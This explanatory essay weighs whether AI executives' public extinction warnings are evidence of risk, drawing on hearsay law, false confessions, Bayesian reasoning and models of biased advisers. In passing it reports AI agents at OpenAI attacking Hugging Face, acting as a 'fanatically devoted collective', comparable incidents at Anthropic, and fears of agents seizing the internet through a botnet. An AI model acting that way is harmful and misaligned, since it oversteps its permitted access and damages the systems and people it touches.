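# Warnings from people who profit from a technology, as evidence of risk

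## The argument and the terms it needs

People who make money from a technology sometimes say in public that it is dangerous. Some listeners take this as strong evidence of danger, reasoning that self-interest should have kept the speaker quiet. Others reply that raising an alarm can also serve the speaker's interests. Courts, economists and historians have encountered versions of this problem. Most of the present dispute concerns artificial intelligence, because the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly said, under their own names, that it could end human life.

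A customer points to a used car, and the dealer advises against it, saying the gearbox is failing. The dealer is a *beneficiary*, which here means a person or firm that stands to gain money, status or power if the product or technology succeeds. His remark may lose him the sale, so it is a *warning against interest*, a public claim of danger from someone whom the claim will probably harm. Most customers would believe it more readily than they would believe his praise of the same car. They would find it less convincing if he then recommended the more expensive car beside it.

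### The 2023 statement and the dispute of 2026

The standard AI case is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, dated 30 May 2023. Its signatories call for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, a computer science prize sometimes compared to the Nobel, for their research on neural networks. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories and remarked on the executives' "unusual position" of warning about a technology they were racing one another to build.

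The dispute returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, and technology shares fell. *AI safety warnings spark tech stock slide* (Nishant and Lakshmi, 2026) reports that Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, responded that the big companies were trying to stifle smaller ones. President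 Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) found the two camps in much the same positions in November.

### Five steps

Those who take the warnings as evidence seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. People who profit from a technology normally play its dangers down.
2. The heads and senior researchers of leading AI companies are playing a danger up.
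3. The best explanation is that they believe in it.
4. They are well placed to know.
5. So the danger is more probable than a listener thought before hearing them.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. It starts from a surprising fact and accepts whichever account makes that fact least surprising, so it can fail at any step where a rival account does as well. The five lines give a listener a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but they don't establish whether it should go from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 40%.

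Decent evidence supports the opening claim about how beneficiaries normally behave. In an interview that CBS News quoted in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Hinton said he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. All three men share the view in question, so they are not neutral witnesses to the industry's earlier silence, but their accounts fit how one would expect an industry to behave.

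But the rule that beneficiaries keep quiet comes from dangers that make a product worse at what the customer wants from it. A car dealer has good reason to hide a failing gearbox, for example. A dealer who says that a sports car is too fast for most drivers is advertising its speed. Critics think the extinction warnings resemble the remark about the sports car. If they are right, the people giving the warnings benefit from the alarm, and the rule does not cover this danger.

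It is mostly a matter of record that the companies are playing a danger up, but the claim depends on which beneficiaries are counted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed the 2023 statement when it came out. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, agreed with Trump in September 2026 that there had been too much alarmism. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that, given the opening premise, we should expect denial from people with something to sell, so we learn little from Huang's denial and more from Amodei's alarm. It is still awkward for the argument that people with comparable stakes and long experience of the technology disagree so completely.

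A warning also depends on which danger someone has chosen to count. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present harms, such as the military use of AI (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A company could play up one risk and play down the rest without contradicting itself.

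It is harder to say how much these warnings should raise an estimate of the risk. The 2023 sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. Hendrycks kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it, so a signer could have thought extinction likely or only a remote chance worth guarding against. The later figures are more definite but measure different outcomes. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Amodei's 25%, which Axios recalled in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, is for things going "really, really badly".

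### Belief and knowledge

Most of the dispute is about the third step, from what the speakers say to what they believe. The 2023 statement could not settle it, because it was close to *cheap talk*, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed a letter asking for a six-month halt to work on the largest models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed that letter, and they would have had to give something up if the halt had happened. A *costly signal* is an act that someone without the belief would lose too much by imitating. The dealer sends one if he tows the car to the scrapyard. The company leaders' signatures on the 2023 statement are therefore not enough to show that they believed it, though their reluctance to back a halt doesn't show that they were pretending, since each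 may have feared that rivals would carry on.

The rival account is that the speakers warn because they benefit from it, either by impressing investors or by bringing about *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. (The dealer would be seeking regulatory capture if he asked the town to license car lots under rules that only his own lot could meet.) The fullest reply is the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The post notes that in 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he was already debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, that Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and that Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Its other main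 evidence is that experts with no company backing them are just as worried.

This is good evidence that the belief is older than the business, but weaker evidence about why the speakers voice it so loudly now. In his 2015 text, Altman already hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", so concern about the technology and a view about who ought to win with it seem to have arrived together. The line between outsiders and insiders is also less clear than the post suggests. It presents Hinton as unaffiliated, but he worked at Google until the month of the statement.

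A larger difficulty is that this defence weakens the fourth step. Axios gave the usual reason for listening to insiders, which is that they see models the public has not seen. But if Amodei held his view in 2013, he did not get it from an unreleased model of 2026. And if outsiders worry as much as insiders do, then whatever insiders see is not adding much to their worry. So the best evidence that the speakers are honest is also evidence that their warnings contain less inside information than they appear to. A defender can reply that the change over time is what matters, because people who began with a general worry have since watched the systems develop and might have been reassured, but were not. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, said in September 2026 that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern, and Axios' own reporters found their contacts inside the companies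 "increasingly spooked". If this pattern is real, it would restore some of the fourth step. So far the evidence for it comes from people inside the companies and reporters who talk to them.

How well placed a speaker is also depends on the claim. Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. As an employee, he is in an excellent position to know that, and to know how quickly the company's models are improving. But he can only forecast whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has built one. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and a founder of online education companies, accepts many of the facts that alarm the insiders, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the code-hosting company Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*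 (2026) reports that he sees them as engineering problems like those that aviation solved. If he is right, the insiders may believe everything they say and still be mistaken about where the facts lead.

They may also all share the same mistake. Ten warnings count as roughly ten pieces of evidence only if they are *independent warnings*, meaning that the people who gave them did not reach their view through the same sources, colleagues or selection. Three salesmen who all heard about the gearbox from one mechanic add nothing to what the mechanic knew. The people who warn about AI know one another. Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders came from OpenAI too, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar fears, told the Associated Press that he counselled Coxon before the resignation. An error in the ideas they share could appear in all their warnings.

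### Three questions that people run together

Much of the public argument is confused because the parties are answering different questions. One is about *sincerity*, whether the speaker believes the warning. Another is about *accuracy*, whether the danger is real regardless of what the speaker believes. A third is how much listeners should change their minds on hearing the warning.

Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is accurate. The dealer may honestly think that the gearbox is failing when the noise comes from a loose exhaust. Or he may invent the fault to sell the more expensive car when the gearbox, unknown to him, really is about to fail. Coxon's remark about marketing stunts addressed only sincerity, so it doesn't answer Ng, who thinks the talk of extinction is false. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats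 the warnings as part of a sales effort, "intentional or not", while allowing that the risks can be real. That claim is about how such talk benefits the companies, and it leaves open whether the warnings are sincere or accurate.

The listener's question is separate from the other two. To answer it, the listener compares how probable the warning was if the risk is real with how probable it was if there is no serious risk. The second probability is the *false-alarm rate*, and the first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A dealer who tells every customer that every car is dangerous may be sincere, but his customers learn nothing about the car in front of them, because he would have said the same of a safe one. Warnings from someone who has been convinced since 2013 that AI threatens humanity could likewise be sincere but not very informative. By the same reasoning, a listener who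 already took account of the warnings in 2023 has no reason to count them again when the same people repeat them in 2026, unless something new prompted the repetition.

### Why neither shortcut works

The argument "they profit, so ignore them" is appealing but has two defects. First, it treats a fact about the speaker as a fact about the machine. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, says that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and that finding out requires looking at the technology. Second, the argument doesn't address warnings from people who don't profit. Alan Turing, who had no AI company to promote, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI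 to humanity* (2026) recalls. The web page does go a little too far, because most legislators and voters cannot examine the technology themselves. They have to rely on what other people tell them, so a speaker's motives help them judge how much weight to give the testimony.

The other defect is that a rule of ignoring everyone with a stake, if applied evenly, excludes reassurances as well as warnings, along with much of the available expertise. Huang profits from AI too. So does Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own AI company, who considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. A listener who ignores them all learns nothing new about the danger and so has no added reason to think it small.

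The opposite rule, "They profit, so believe them," also fails for Huang and Amodei. Both profit, but they contradict each other, so no rule can require belief in both. Its defenders would say that only Amodei speaks against his interest. They may be right, but they need to show it, because someone can profit from a technology without standing to lose by a particular warning about it. Both dealers make their living selling cars, but the one who warns about the bad gearbox loses a sale, while the one who warns about the sports car may gain one. Even when a warning plainly hurts the speaker, the most a listener can conclude from the rule is that the speaker is sincere.

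One speaker in the Canadian parliamentary record at openparliament.ca, who had been in the field since long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, called it "demonstrably false" that the extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt. In the same answer, the speaker allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. One person can give a real warning and promote a product, even in the same speech, because a warning has several audiences. The same words may lead a senator to consider a ban and an investor to consider investing. A chief executive, an employee with shares and a researcher who has just resigned also stand to gain or lose different things by saying them.

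## How courts and historians judge statements against interest

Judges often hear from people who make a damaging admission and tell a convenient story in the same conversation. *Hearsay* is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a lawyer offers as proof of what it asserts. American federal judges normally keep it from the jury, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which Congress enacted in 1975, makes an exception for statements against the speaker's interest.

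### The hearsay exception

The exception applies only if the speaker, whom lawyers call the *declarant*, is unavailable to testify. A declarant who is dead or refuses to answer counts as unavailable. *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019) describes a prosecution in which the defence wanted to use a statement by a man named Rogers, who would almost surely have invoked his right to silence if the defence had called him.

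The statement must also be one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it. According to the text that Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces, it must go strongly against the declarant's financial or property interests, badly weaken one of their legal claims, or expose them to civil or criminal liability.

In the leading case on the hearsay exception for statements against interest, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor listed four ways in which an out-of-court statement can mislead: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived the events, may remember them badly, or may have meant something other than what the listener understood. Harm to the speaker is a good reason to rule out lying. It does much less to rule out the other three, although people probably check their facts more carefully before saying something that could harm them. In the terms of the AI dispute, the exception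 mainly tests sincerity, not accuracy. Even when a statement meets the exception, the judge decides only that the jury may hear it, and the jurors can still disbelieve it.

In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the declarant to prosecution must be supported by corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate that it is trustworthy. According to an evidence treatise on vLex, before 2010 the text of the rule required this only when the statement would clear the accused. In such cases, a friend might falsely confess to the crime, or the defendant might invent the friend's confession. The 2010 amendment extended the requirement to statements that the prosecution offers.

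Since the latest change took effect on 1 December 2024, federal judges must consider all the circumstances in which the declarant spoke and any evidence that supports or undermines the statement, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*. The drafting committee's note, printed in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, gives the example of a third person who confesses to the crime. The judge must consider the confession's timing and spontaneity, the person's likely motives, and whether any evidence places that person near the scene. The treatise on vLex had described a narrower inquiry, in which the corroboration concerned the trustworthiness of the statement and not the information in it.

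### Williamson v. United States

According to FindLaw's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris's rental car for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris told Donald Walton, a federal drug agent, that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson, that it came from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, and that he was to leave it in a particular dumpster that night. When Walton prepared to stage the delivery, Harris changed his story. He said he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster and was driving the drugs to Atlanta for Williamson. He also said Williamson had been ahead of him in another rental car and had turned around in time to see the police at the open trunk. Harris refused to let Walton record any of this or to sign a written version.

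Harris also refused to testify at Williamson's trial, even after the prosecution gave him immunity and the judge held him in contempt. The judge therefore let Walton repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to set the judgment aside, but for different reasons.

O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that are against the speaker's interest, not the whole story around them. When Harris said he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, he gave up his only possible defence, so that remark was plainly against his interest. Naming Williamson did him little harm and may have helped him, because courts often give shorter sentences to minor offenders who help catch major ones. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," O'Connor wrote, and she noted that the parts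 of Harris's first account that did not incriminate him had turned out to be false. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to examine the confession remark by remark.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, but warned against reading remarks without their context. He imagined a robber who says he parked his blue Edsel outside the bank with the keys in the ignition. Parking is lawful, but the remark still helps convict him. Naming an accomplice, in his view, does not by itself make a remark less valuable.

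Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with 19 kilograms of cocaine, so a denial had little prospect of saving him. His admissions therefore added hardly anything to the case against him, while the rest of his story shifted the blame to Williamson. As her argument shows, an admission harms the speaker only to the extent that it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it.

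Justice Anthony Kennedy and two other justices wanted to admit more. As O'Connor read his opinion, a court could admit a narrative that damages the speaker overall, except for the parts that clearly serve the speaker. Most people react in roughly the same way to a confession, and to a chief executive who says something alarming about his own industry.

Harris may well have been telling the truth about Williamson. The luggage carried the initials of Williamson's sister, the glove compartment held an envelope addressed to Williamson, and none of the justices found that Harris had lied. O'Connor argued that Harris's confession to something else was no reason to believe what he said about Williamson.

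### False confessions

O'Connor called it a "common sense notion" that people seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But innocent people sometimes confess. In 1989 New York police questioned five teenagers, aged 14 to 16, about the rape and beating of a jogger in Central Park. Four of them confessed on videotape. They later said they had expected to go home if they said what the police wanted to hear. Each put himself at the scene but blamed others for the worst of the violence. O'Connor had described this mixture of self-incrimination and blame-shifting, but here the self-incriminating part was false too.

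In 2002 Matias Reyes, who was already serving a life sentence, said he had attacked the Central Park jogger alone, and a court vacated the teenagers' convictions. He risked very little by confessing, since the time limit for prosecuting him had passed. The reasoning behind the hearsay rule would therefore give his confession less weight than the teenagers' confessions, but it was far better evidence because his DNA matched the DNA from the crime.

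False confessions appear in a substantial share of known miscarriages of justice. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counted 375 DNA exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2020 and found false confessions in 29% of them. The National Registry of Exonerations, which also includes cases without DNA evidence, had recorded more than 3,500 exonerations by 2025, roughly one in eight of them with a false confession. These figures cover only convictions that were overturned, so they don't measure the share of all confessions that are false, which is probably much lower.

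In a 1996 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Nobody had pressed it, yet 69% signed a confession. The students risked only an angry phone call from a professor, so the result is weak evidence about confessions that lead to prison. But it shows that pressure can produce a false admission within minutes.

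The real cases all involve a more immediate interest. A boy who has been in an interrogation room all night wants to leave, and prison is a distant possibility that he may not believe in. An observer who considers only the prison sentence will conclude that no innocent person would confess. Observers can make the same mistake about companies. A warning that might cost a firm revenue in two years could help its chief executive reassure worried employees this week. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Amodei's essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. That doesn't prove that Amodei wrote the essay to calm his staff, but someone who considers only its effect on investors would miss that possibility.

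### The criterion of embarrassment

California's version of Rule 804(b)(3) also admits statements that risk making the speaker an object of "hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace in the community", which the federal rule does not cover. Historians, especially those who study the life of Jesus, use a similar idea called the *criterion of embarrassment*. If a story would have embarrassed the people who passed it on, they probably did not invent it.

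Historians' usual example is the baptism of Jesus. John the Baptist offered baptism for the forgiveness of sins, and early Christians came to believe that Jesus was sinless and John's superior, so a story in which John baptises Jesus was awkward for them. Mark's gospel, generally thought to be the earliest, tells it without comment. Matthew adds a conversation in which John protests that Jesus ought to be baptising him. Luke mentions John's imprisonment before the baptism, and the Gospel of John never describes the baptism. Most historians conclude that it happened, and that later writers were trying to soften a fact too well known to leave out.

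The main objection to the criterion of embarrassment is that we often do not know what embarrassed the author's own community. Mark shows no discomfort with Jesus's baptism, and his account ends with a voice from heaven calling Jesus a beloved son, so his readers may have liked the story. Only later authors show embarrassment, and their discomfort can't show that the first teller had a reason not to invent it. John Meier, a biblical scholar who relied on the criterion in *A Marginal Jew* (1991), recognized the problem. Jesus's cry from the cross, asking why God has forsaken him, is the opening line of Psalm 22. First-century Jews knew that kind of lament as a form of prayer, so they may not have heard it as the terrible admission it seems to a modern reader.

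This objection is serious for the AI warnings. If the head of an airline said that flying might kill everyone, his colleagues would be appalled. At Anthropic, a similar remark about AI is probably ordinary and may even win respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he entered the field in 2014 to speed up medical research but was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He also says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Outsiders may therefore overestimate how embarrassing the warnings are for the people who make them, because they are judging by the norms of a different community.

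### Amodei's essay, claim by claim

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to slow how quickly they make their models more capable. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. A court would not need Rule 804(b)(3) to hear any of this, since Amodei is available to answer questions. But readers can try O'Connor's method on his text, as on any text, by asking whether a reasonable chief executive in his position would have made each remark only if he believed it.

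In September 2026 he was preparing to sell shares. Infobae, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion in the largest initial public offering in history.

| Amodei's claim | Effect on Anthropic | Would O'Connor's test credit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, happened at Anthropic | Hurts | Yes |
| Anthropic chooses what its risk reports include and omit | Hurts | Yes |
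| We still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models | Hurts, along with rivals | Yes, with less force |
| AI has begun to help build its successors, including at Anthropic | Hurts with regulators, may help with investors | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" | Helps, as a rival's failure | No |
| AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years | Helps | No |
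| Anthropic has tried to put prudence over profit | Helps | No |
| Banks sometimes have supervisors working among their staff | Neutral | No, but anyone can check it |
| Companies should slow down together | Disputed | Not without more evidence |

The admissions near the top of the table are like Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine. They concern Anthropic's own conduct, and a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer could quote them against the company. According to Infobae, Amodei says the incidents came partly from imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out the line about the risk reports because it is an admission that hundreds of pages of disclosure can still leave things out.

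Ginsburg would probably have been less impressed. Anthropic had already published the account of the incidents that the essay links to, so repeating them did the company little further harm. The line about the risk reports also supports Amodei's case for outside evaluators, the part of the plan his company had chosen to lead on. These remarks are still the best evidence in the essay by the standard of the hearsay rule, but they bear only on how well one company controls and understands its models, not directly on extinction.

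The most frightening passages do not get the same credit. Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which was OpenAI's failure, and a speaker describing a rival's failure is much like Harris describing Williamson. Amodei does say it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's problem. Readers also need not rely on him for the facts, since the essay links to an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But he also worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Even if saying so hurt Anthropic badly, under the rule that would be evidence only of his sincerity.

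The call to slow down is harder to judge. Read with Scalia's attention to context, it seems to go against Anthropic's interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to go public, and a company selling that much growth does not obviously gain by asking for less of it. But Karpf also argues that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader may be glad to see everyone slow down together. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to saying that the proposal is not against his interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backs restrictions on chips for China, which would hold back foreign competitors. Infobae points out that Anthropic committed on its own only to letting others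 watch it, while any actual slowdown depended on rivals and governments. Kennedy's approach might let the proposal gain credibility from the admissions around it, but O'Connor's would not.

Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right. But although the claim looks neutral, it belongs with those that help his company, because it excuses the company for not having slowed down then. O'Connor thought self-excusing statements were the ones people are most likely to make when they are false.

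Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators is a promise, so it can be tested by whether he keeps it. Infobae reports that the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In his November follow-up, Amodei says that evaluators have begun work and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices would have been costly, but the claim that Anthropic made them is favourable to the company, so a judge using O'Connor's test would want to see the accounts.

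## How much a warning should change a belief

Jurors who hear a statement against interest still have to decide how far to believe it, and so does anyone who reads Amodei's essay. Probability theory has a standard method for this, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance that a danger is real is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

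The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the risk is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk isn't real. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Raising someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 2% takes a ratio of about 2, while raising it from 1% to 40% takes a ratio of about 66.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often executives warn about harmless technologies. Readers who prefer other figures can apply the same rule to them.

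Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. Then the head of a company that makes it warns the public, even though the warning will hurt him. He may well keep quiet even about a real danger, so say there is a 30% chance that he warns if the danger is real. If there is no serious danger, he has almost no reason to speak, and the chance is 3%. The warning is therefore ten times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's odds should rise from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53%.

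Suppose instead that the person warning makes money from it, perhaps because it impresses investors, and that he warns with probability 0.60 if the risk is real and 0.40 if it isn't. His warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is real, so a listener who thought the risk had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 14%.

| Effect of the warning on the speaker | Chance he warns if the risk is real | Chance he warns if there is no serious risk | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
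|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hurts him | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7% |
| It pays him | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Listener cannot tell (even odds) | 0.45 | 0.215 | 2.1 | 19% | 7% |

The speaker who gains from warning warns of 60% of real dangers, while the other speaker warns of only 30%. But the first speaker also warns so often when there is no danger that his warning should change a belief only a little.

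The bottom row applies to most listeners, who don't know whether the warning hurts the speaker or benefits him. If they think the two equally likely, their belief in the risk should end at about 19%. This is lower than the midpoint of 53% and 14%, about 33%, because people who gain from warnings give more of them, so the warning is also evidence about the motive. With these figures, a listener who began with even odds should think, after hearing the warning, that there is an 88% chance the speaker gains from it. Even if a listener was 90% sure beforehand that the warning would hurt the speaker, his belief in the risk should rise only to about 35%.

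The false-alarm rate, the chance that a speaker would warn about a harmless technology, matters most. If the speaker whom the warning hurts were three points more likely to warn about a real danger (0.33 instead of 0.30), the listener would end up 55% sure of the danger instead of 53%. If his false-alarm rate rose by the same three points, from 0.03 to 0.06, the listener would end up only 36% sure. Someone who would warn about a harmless technology 40% of the time can't produce a ratio above 2.5, even if he never misses a real danger, so he can't take the listener past 22%.

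Honest mistakes count towards the false-alarm rate as well as lies, so proof that an executive is sincere removes only part of it.

The ratio can even fall below 1. Companies with weak products might talk up the danger to seem powerful, while companies with strong products have no need to. A listener who thought so should become less worried on hearing a warning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a similar effect in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of them. Some researchers take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but the paper shows that it can also arise in a model of rational voters.

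### Silence as evidence

If a warning raises the listener's estimate of the risk, its absence must lower it. When a warning would hurt the speaker, he stays silent with probability 0.70 if the risk is real and 0.97 if it isn't. The ratio is about 0.72, so the listener's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 7%, because the listener already expected silence.

Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* illustrates the general point with a car advertisement. If you expect to like the car more after watching the ad, you should already have adjusted your opinion. You can reasonably think better of a car because its maker chose to advertise to you, but only if you would have thought worse of it if the maker hadn't. The worked example follows this rule. The listener has about a 6% chance of hearing a warning and raising their estimate to 53%, and a 94% chance of hearing nothing and lowering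 it to 7%, which averages out to the original 10%.

People who cite warnings from AI executives rarely apply the rule to the executives who say nothing. If one company head warns and seven others in the same position stay silent, their silence cancels his warning almost exactly, and the listener is back at about 10%. This calculation assumes that all eight have thought about the question and that they reach their views separately, which in practice they don't. Still, a listener who counts the signatures on the 2023 statement should give some weight to the missing ones, such as those of Meta's leaders.

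Silence can also have reasons unrelated to safety. *Calibrate Your Ad Response* notes that the side that is ahead in a contest avoids anything that might unsettle people's opinions, so it may be silent because it is confident that it is winning. A chip company with more orders than it can fill, for example, would rather nobody raised the subject of safety.

A company's silence about safety is stronger evidence of risk when the company could prove its system safe. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, from models in which they can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If a company could let outsiders test whether its system is safe but refuses, listeners have reason to suspect that the results are bad. They have much less reason if no such test exists, and nobody has a test that would prove a future superintelligence safe.

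### When an enthusiast advises against

The example takes the probabilities of warning as given, but economists and political scientists have tried to derive them from what the speaker wants. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert asked how a rational decision maker would use advice that takes effort to obtain and may be wrong. He found that it can be rational to consult advisers who share one's own leaning, though this usually looks like poor thinking. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains his reasoning that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

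Letterie and Swank (1997) built a simple game on Calvert's idea in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*. In an example with made-up figures, a minister leans towards a project that is worth 2 to her plus an unknown amount, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. Her advisers know the amount and have leanings of their own.

An enthusiast with a leaning of +8 wants to drop the project only if the unknown amount is below −8. If he says no, the minister learns that the amount is between −10 and −8, or about −9 on average. The project is then worth about −7 to her, so she drops it. An opponent with a leaning of −8 says no whenever the amount is below +8, which happens nine times in ten. When he says no, the amount averages −1 and the project is still worth +1 to her, so she goes ahead, as she would have without his advice.

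The minister should treat a no from the enthusiast as strong evidence against the project, because he says no only when matters are very bad. For the same reason, his warning comes late. When the unknown amount is between −8 and −2, which happens in 30% of cases, she would be better off without the project, but he still recommends it. Letterie and Swank find that the best adviser for her is one whose leaning matches her own.

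Governments that want advice on AI can choose between academics, who may know less about the newest models, and company researchers, who have more at stake. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, analyse a leader's similar choice between an adviser who shares her aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. If the informed adviser's bias keeps growing, the leader eventually does better to replace him.

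In these models, an enthusiast who says no wants the minister to drop the project, but most of the executives who warn about AI do not want to drop it. They say that the technology could kill everyone, yet they continue to build it while asking for rules or a slower pace. That is closer to "yes, with conditions", which an enthusiast may say even about a project he strongly favors. A researcher who resigns and asks for the work to stop fits the models better, though what he gives up by leaving also matters. Calvert's reasoning also requires the decision maker to know which way the adviser leans, and people disagree about which way the AI companies lean.

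### Why it took Nixon

Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, and in the early 1970s he opened relations with communist China. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain why voters may accept such a step more readily from a politician they would expect to oppose it. Leaders know more than voters about whether circumstances make a policy wise, but voters suspect them of proposing what they wanted anyway.

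In the working paper of the same name, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) describe a version with a referendum. A left-wing leader can leave things as they are or ask voters to approve a left-wing or a right-wing policy. Only he knows whether circumstances call for the left-wing policy, the right-wing policy or neither. He leans left enough to propose the left-wing policy even when circumstances call for neither, but not so much that he resists the right-wing policy when circumstances clearly call for it.

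Voters know that the left-wing politician proposes the right-wing policy only when circumstances call for it, so when he does, they believe it is needed and approve it. If he proposes the left-wing policy, they can't tell whether he is responding to circumstances or following his usual preference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that circumstances call for the left-wing policy and a 10% chance that they call for the right-wing one. A left-wing proposal then raises voters' belief that the policy is needed from 10% to only 11%, while a right-wing proposal raises it from 10% to 100%. Bayes' rule gives such an extreme result because he never proposes the right-wing policy when it isn't needed.

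A left-wing leader can have what Cukierman and Tommasi call a "cry wolf" problem. Sometimes a left-wing policy really is needed, but voters reject it because he would have proposed it whether or not it was needed. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that credibility depends on the combination of politician and policy. Nixon was more credible when he proposed peace with China than he would have been if he had asked for more missiles.

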